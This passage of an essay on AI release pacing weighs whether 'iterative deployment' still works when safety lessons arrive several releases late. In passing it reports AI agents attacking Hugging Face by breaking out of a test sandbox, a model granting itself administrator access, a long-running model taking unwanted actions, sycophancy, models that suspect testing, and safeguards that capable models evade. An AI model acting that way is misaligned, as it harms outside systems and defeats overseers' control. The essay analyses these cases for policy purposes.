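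exp(−(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)).

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, so it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Engineers can track perplexity continuously during pretraining, so a regulator could act before a model is finished, and a model can't improve its result by hacking the scoring program. Perplexity also measures what the training achieved, while the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations measures how much computing the developer used. But perplexity depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens, so a law would have to specify the text and adjust for differences in tokenization. The larger problem is that post-training and longer reasoning can make a model far more capable at mathematics or hacking without improving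 its prediction of ordinary text. A perplexity threshold would therefore suit a new base model better than the point releases that developers build on it.

### Have releases slowed?

The day after releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI claimed that its new requirements slow releases. The dates give the claim some support, since GPT-6.2 Astra came 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, compared with the earlier average of 56 days. If OpenAI had also released GPT-6.1 Astra in October, it would have shipped two new versions in those 75 days. But the company had already taken 77 days between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so 75 days is within its normal range. Users also got Sol and Luna between the two Astra releases.

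Anthropic's record is similar. Fable 5.2 came out 48 days after Opus 5.5, nearly twice the 26 days that Sullivan found between the company's flagships from July to September, but about the same as its average gap in the first half of the year. As for the hold on new frontier models, only 24 days had passed since Fable 5.2 when UA.News compared the two companies' proposals on 3 December. At Anthropic's recent pace, a hold that short might not have delayed any releases.

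Google is the best comparison because it announced no similar pause. It released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November 2026. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic may have delayed particular models by weeks and probably prevented one release, but they didn't make it easier to keep up with all three companies that autumn.

### Objections and replies

Several critics doubt Anthropic's delay because they can't verify it. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company knew the original date in November or will see the run begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Anthropic had already told prospective investors about the delay on 26 October, as a business risk in the filing for its share listing. A commenter called Archimedes on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent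 the next weeks on post-training anyway.

A false statement in the filing would expose Anthropic to legal action, so the filing is also evidence that the delay is real, as Tech Trenches accepts. Another commenter, Jacob Young, thought that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public announcement. These replies make it likely that Anthropic moved a date, but they don't show how much work the move delayed. Embedded evaluators could settle that if they were free to publish what they saw. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the August pauses were a good first step, but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of case-by-case decisions.

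The 14-day rule exempts safety work, but Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, and the line is often unclear. A better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning, for example, could make it both safer and more capable. Tech Trenches compares the rule to written instructions that its author has seen a coding agent ignore. Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments and wants a law because he agrees that voluntary rules aren't enough. thezvi supports much of the plan but doubts that audits or risk reports would have "teeth". Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to comply with California's frontier AI law while keeping a separate policy of its own, and thezvi expects companies to do the same again if it suits them.

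Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, fears that strict rules would protect the companies that asked for them. He thinks only large laboratories can afford the lawyers, so they would help write the rules and then shut others out. He also objects that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. The proposal answers part of this criticism, because it exempts companies that aren't at the frontier and wouldn't protect developers who obey the law from being sued for harm. But the exemption helps least when a smaller company is about to reach the frontier, because the company would then have to follow all the rules at once, without its rivals' staff or income. The concern about officials is harder to dismiss, and an agency that could extend waiting periods would need limits on its power and a right of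 appeal against its decisions.

The remaining objection is that rivals won't slow down. A report summarised by Fudan University concludes that one laboratory pausing alone would achieve much less than a collective pause, because it would fall behind without making the others any safer. The report favours a pause that begins only if leading laboratories in several countries stop together and can verify that the others have stopped. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, uses the same reasoning to defend Anthropic's short delay. If Anthropic's leaders believe that things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds powerful AI first and a 60% chance when someone else does, then they would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. Dearnaley offers those two numbers as an illustration, but the conclusion depends entirely on them, and most AI companies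 could convince themselves of similar ones.

Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He pairs his waiting period with tighter controls on China's access to chips and data centres, and puts the American lead at six to twelve months at most. thezvi thinks the lead is large enough to make China manageable. He wants Amodei to say whether he would still reject a pause if every relevant developer took part. If Amodei would, then competition isn't his main reason for continuing.

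## Is the practice still iterative if lessons arrive several releases late?

The practice is still iterative if the word means that lessons from earlier models eventually reach later ones. No leading developer has made it a general rule to hold back each model until it has learned from the last one, so the practice isn't iterative in that stricter sense. OpenAI's stated aims fall somewhere between the two. They are compatible with late lessons about faults that people notice and can undo, but not about faults that could do severe or permanent harm.

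### How many releases a lesson misses

If a lesson takes *L* days to learn and a developer releases a model every *T* days, an average of *L*/*T* more models come out before anyone can use the lesson, since an incident can begin on any day between two releases. The table sets *L* at 84 days, about as long as OpenAI took to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach.

| Releases counted | *T* in days | Releases before the lesson is ready |
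|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's new generations, GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 877 | 0.1 |
| OpenAI's main line, GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 125 | 0.7 |
| OpenAI's main line, GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 56 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic's flagships, second half of 2026 | 26 | 3.2 |

Comparing 0.1 with 1.5 greatly overstates the change, because the first figure leaves out every update between GPT-4 and GPT-5. When both are counted the same way, OpenAI's figure rose from 0.7 to 1.5. A lesson that takes 84 days to learn used to come too late for one main-line release about two times in three, but now it always comes too late for at least one, and half the time for two.

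Any count of releases also depends on how developers divide their work into releases, which has less effect on measures of capability. At the current rate of 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the frontier rises about 3.5 points in 84 days, a little less than half the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the earlier rate of about 8 points a year, it rose 1.8 points in 84 days. Measured in either releases or capability, a lesson that takes 84 days now arrives roughly twice as late as it did in 2023.

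### What the ratio leaves out

Some remedies don't have to wait for a new model. OpenAI began restoring the old GPT-4o three days after it finished rolling out the sycophantic update, which is about 5% of a 56-day release interval.

Lessons can also vary widely around the average. If half take 10 days and half take 158, the average is still 84. But with a release every 56 days, most of the quick lessons arrive before the next model, while the slow ones come too late for the next two or three. The slow lessons are likely to include the hard ones, such as why a model behaves as it does.

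Developers can also study several problems at once. If OpenAI released a model every 56 days and started an 84-day investigation with each release, it would have one or two investigations under way at any time and finish one every 56 days. Each new model could then include a new lesson, but from the model two versions earlier. If releases were 26 days apart, the lesson would come from four versions earlier, and the company would need enough staff for three or four investigations at a time.

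Outside groups can't always expand their work like this. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that researchers often share a single connection to a new model, with a cap on its use. They reach the cap quickly and can't finish large evaluations before the release, even if they hire more people.

### Three meanings of "iterative"

People who argue about the word may have any of three things in mind:

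- Models come out in sequence.
- Lessons from earlier models reach later ones, even if they arrive late.
- The next release waits until the lessons of the last one are in.

Releasing models in sequence can't make them safer by itself, since every company that sells a second version of a product does the same. OpenAI's Sam Altman told a developers' conference that "gradual iterative deployment" was the best way to address AI's safety challenges. Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher at the Florida Institute of Technology, objected in a 2023 article for The Hill, *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, that Altman hadn't explained how repeated releases would fix anything. He called the phrase "utterly empty as a safety measure" and compared the approach to a drug company selling a drug with known safety problems so that people could get a feel for the future. He wanted AI companies to test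 their products on informed volunteers first.

Mizrahi was right that a release fixes nothing unless someone learns from it and acts. But Altman had described a feedback loop in his essay that February, and OpenAI has since used feedback to fix its models, so "utterly empty" is too strong. The drug comparison works better as an example of waiting for results. In a clinical trial, a company needs good results from a small group before it gives the drug to a larger one. The company also has years to test the same drug, whereas OpenAI replaces its main model about every two months.

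OpenAI's 2025 statement on safety can support two of the three meanings. OpenAI wrote that the way to make the next system safe is to "learn from the current system". Taken literally, this means the lesson has to arrive before the next release. If releases are 56 days apart, a lesson that takes 84 days arrives too late unless the company delays the next release. Elsewhere in the statement, the company claims only that deployment "guides the research for the next generation of safety measures, systems, and practices", which late lessons can still do.

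The looser reading is reasonable for a point release that changes little. But Altman's original argument was that people should make their mistakes while the stakes are low. A late lesson serves that purpose only if the models released in the meantime can't do much more damage than the model it came from. For the worst dangers, OpenAI already requires safeguards before release, and in late 2026 Altman moved further towards waiting. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes him as wanting limits on superintelligence that "can increase over time as confidence in safety measures increases". Under such a rule, a stronger model would have to wait for evidence about safety, however long that took.

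### Reasons to keep the word

At least once, OpenAI paused access to a model to learn from its failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods, which the company gave to some of its staff. The model took unwanted actions that the existing tests hadn't caught, so OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access only after this work.

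All of this happened inside the company. *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that "deployment" can include use within a laboratory, whereas "release" means use outside it. A developer can therefore deploy a model, learn from it and change it before the public gets access. But internal use can cause harm. On 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI published its account, it discovered that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The company had learned to watch one long-running model closely, but it hadn't yet applied that lesson to the hacking test that led to the attack.

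Software companies release much more often than AI developers, and few people doubt that they iterate. They have ways to limit the damage from each mistake. In a shadow deployment, a new model processes real requests but users never see its answers. In a canary release, a small share of users gets the new version while engineers compare it with the old one, ready to switch back. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a paper on software development, describes such methods as compensating for what tests can't predict. It cites an interview study by Shankar and colleagues whose title quotes a practitioner: "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production".

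A canary release can reveal rare faults quickly. In April 2025, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If 1% of them had each given a new model one task, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would have appeared about 500 times. But engineers will only see the fault if they measure the right thing, and OpenAI did not do so in its small trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o.

Frequent releases also deliver some remedies sooner. When a remedy needs a new model, users wait on average half a release interval for it after engineers have it ready. If a lesson takes 84 days to learn, users live with the fault for about 147 days when releases come every 125 days, and about 112 days when they come every 56. More models carry the fault in the second case, but users are rid of it five weeks earlier. I find this the best argument for short intervals, because it holds even when every lesson is late.

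The steps between OpenAI's main-line models have also become smaller, and so closer to what Trager thought would suit iterative deployment. A release can still fail its tests, as GPT-6.1 Astra did.

Some lessons would be hard to learn without releasing a model. OpenAI opened its programming interface in June 2020 and reported about two years later that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. A company that tried to predict every misuse before release might prepare for the wrong ones.

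### Reasons to drop it

Zvi Mowshowitz supported iterative deployment for the models of early 2025, but argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that it is worthwhile only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop". He thought OpenAI released models mainly for commercial reasons, and that it was essentially a coincidence that safety also favored release for the time being. If he is right, OpenAI will have a strong reason to keep releasing models after safety becomes a reason to stop.

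His condition matters most when harm can't be undone. thezvi found it strange to respond to serious uncertainty about a model by deploying it when the deployment might be irreversible. He would allow faster releases on a developer's own servers than with open weights, because the developer can still switch the model off. But switching it off doesn't recover data that an agent has already copied. Chaudhry told Nolan that OpenAI's approach was "reckless experimenting on the public". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, told her much the same and wanted companies to test models properly in sandboxes first. The Hugging Face attack weakens the case for relying on sandboxes, because the agents broke out of a closed test environment.

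*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay about artificial superintelligence, compares the problem to a space probe. Mars Observer cost $813 million and lost contact after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours during the flight, which exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could learn from the loss, but they couldn't bring the probe back and replace the valve.

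For AI, the equivalent would be what some researchers call the "first critical try". *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* ties the term to the first moment, if there is one, when AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. In a reply to the essay on irretrievability, a commenter quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks people often confuse the claim that developers must get that moment right the first time with the claim that they can't learn by trial and error beforehand. The first claim may be true, but developers can still learn a great deal before that moment. Christiano's distinction is sound, and it makes the timing of lessons more important, because a lesson that arrives two releases late is still useful unless one of those releases is the critical one.

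Trial and error also depends on people being able to see faults. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that it could fail if capability jumps suddenly or if a model behaves well to deceive its testers. The essay concludes that safety research should concentrate on such cases, because people will probably fix visible problems anyway. It does not show that trial and error usually fails. But good behaviour in tests is already hard to interpret, because GPT-6 Astra often suspected that it was being tested.

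Successive models can also share a fault, particularly if a developer builds them on the same base or trains them in the same environments. Two models took part in the Hugging Face attack, and Axios reported that a third, from Astra's family, gave itself administrator access in a separate run. Developers learn less from releasing several models with the same fault than from releasing several with different faults.

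Some habits pass to the next model without anyone choosing them. People post a model's answers online, and developers later train new models on text from the web, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5 after releasing GPT-3. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) studies this process with planning problems. The researchers discarded a model's failed solutions, mixed the successful ones into the original training data and trained the next model on the result. The paper also proves that, with suitable weighting, this is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning with a reward of one for each kept answer and zero for each discarded one. A computer can check the solution to a planning problem, but on the web users decide what to share, and their choices set a reward that the developer neither chose nor fully controls. A later model could therefore learn the wrong thing from an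 earlier one, even if it learns quickly.

Developers hope that one safeguard will catch what another misses. A 2025 essay on Anthropic's alignment blog compares this to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter, and proposes many largely independent ways to catch a misaligned model and correct course, including after deployment. If each of four independent safeguards missed one dangerous action in ten, all four together would miss one in 10,000. But thezvi expects a more capable model to get past several safeguards with the same skills. If all four always failed together, they would miss one in ten, the same as a single safeguard.

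Lessons can also become outdated. thezvi counts GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and OpenAI's Deep Research tool as plausible cases in which AI changed abruptly enough to make old precautions unsuitable. Limits on what a model can access remain useful when the model improves, but a test or filter built around one model's weaknesses is more likely to need replacing.

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to wait. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer, "We typically repeat evaluations as a frontier AI nears or completes training." The same developer "may choose to reevaluate certain models" after it revises its framework. Neither statement requires the company to explain the last model's incidents before releasing another. OpenAI's safety cases could fill this gap if they had to list every serious unexplained incident. But *Open Problems in Frontier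 AI Risk Management* (2026) treats as an open question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes this fast.

Karnofsky (2024) defends imperfect rules of this kind in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He argues that rigorous research on AI risk could take decades to mature, so companies should adopt rough commitments early and improve them as they learn, much as they do with their products. He suggests judging companies by how often they revise their rules and whether they resolve the open questions. Anthropic does well on frequency, since its policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 between February and July 2026. But version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause, so frequent revision doesn't guarantee stricter rules.

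### What waiting would involve

A developer can release a model to some users before others. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this as a game between a defender, who repairs software, and an attacker, who exploits it. In a public release, both get the new AI model at once, while in a pre-release only the defender gets it and the attacker has to use the previous generation. A better model lets the defender prepare a repair sooner but doesn't speed up installing it on many computers, so the head start helps. Pre-release works against human attackers but does less about faults in the AI model itself, because the defenders receive those too.

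Making every developer wait 84 days between releases would cut OpenAI's main-line releases from about 6.5 to 4.3 a year. If research continued at the same speed, each release would be a bigger step, about 3.5 points on Epoch's index instead of 2.4. OpenAI would have more time to learn from each model, but the lessons would be less likely to hold for the next one. To keep the steps at 2.4 points with an 84-day wait, OpenAI would have to slow progress to about 10 points a year, roughly 30% below the current rate.

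That is close to the slowdown Amodei called for in September 2026. How far developers would have to slow down depends on which lessons they wait for. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) doubts that researchers will know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If learning how to align it took five years, OpenAI would release about 33 more main-line models in that time at its recent pace. Lifland therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, while Amodei still rejects a pause.
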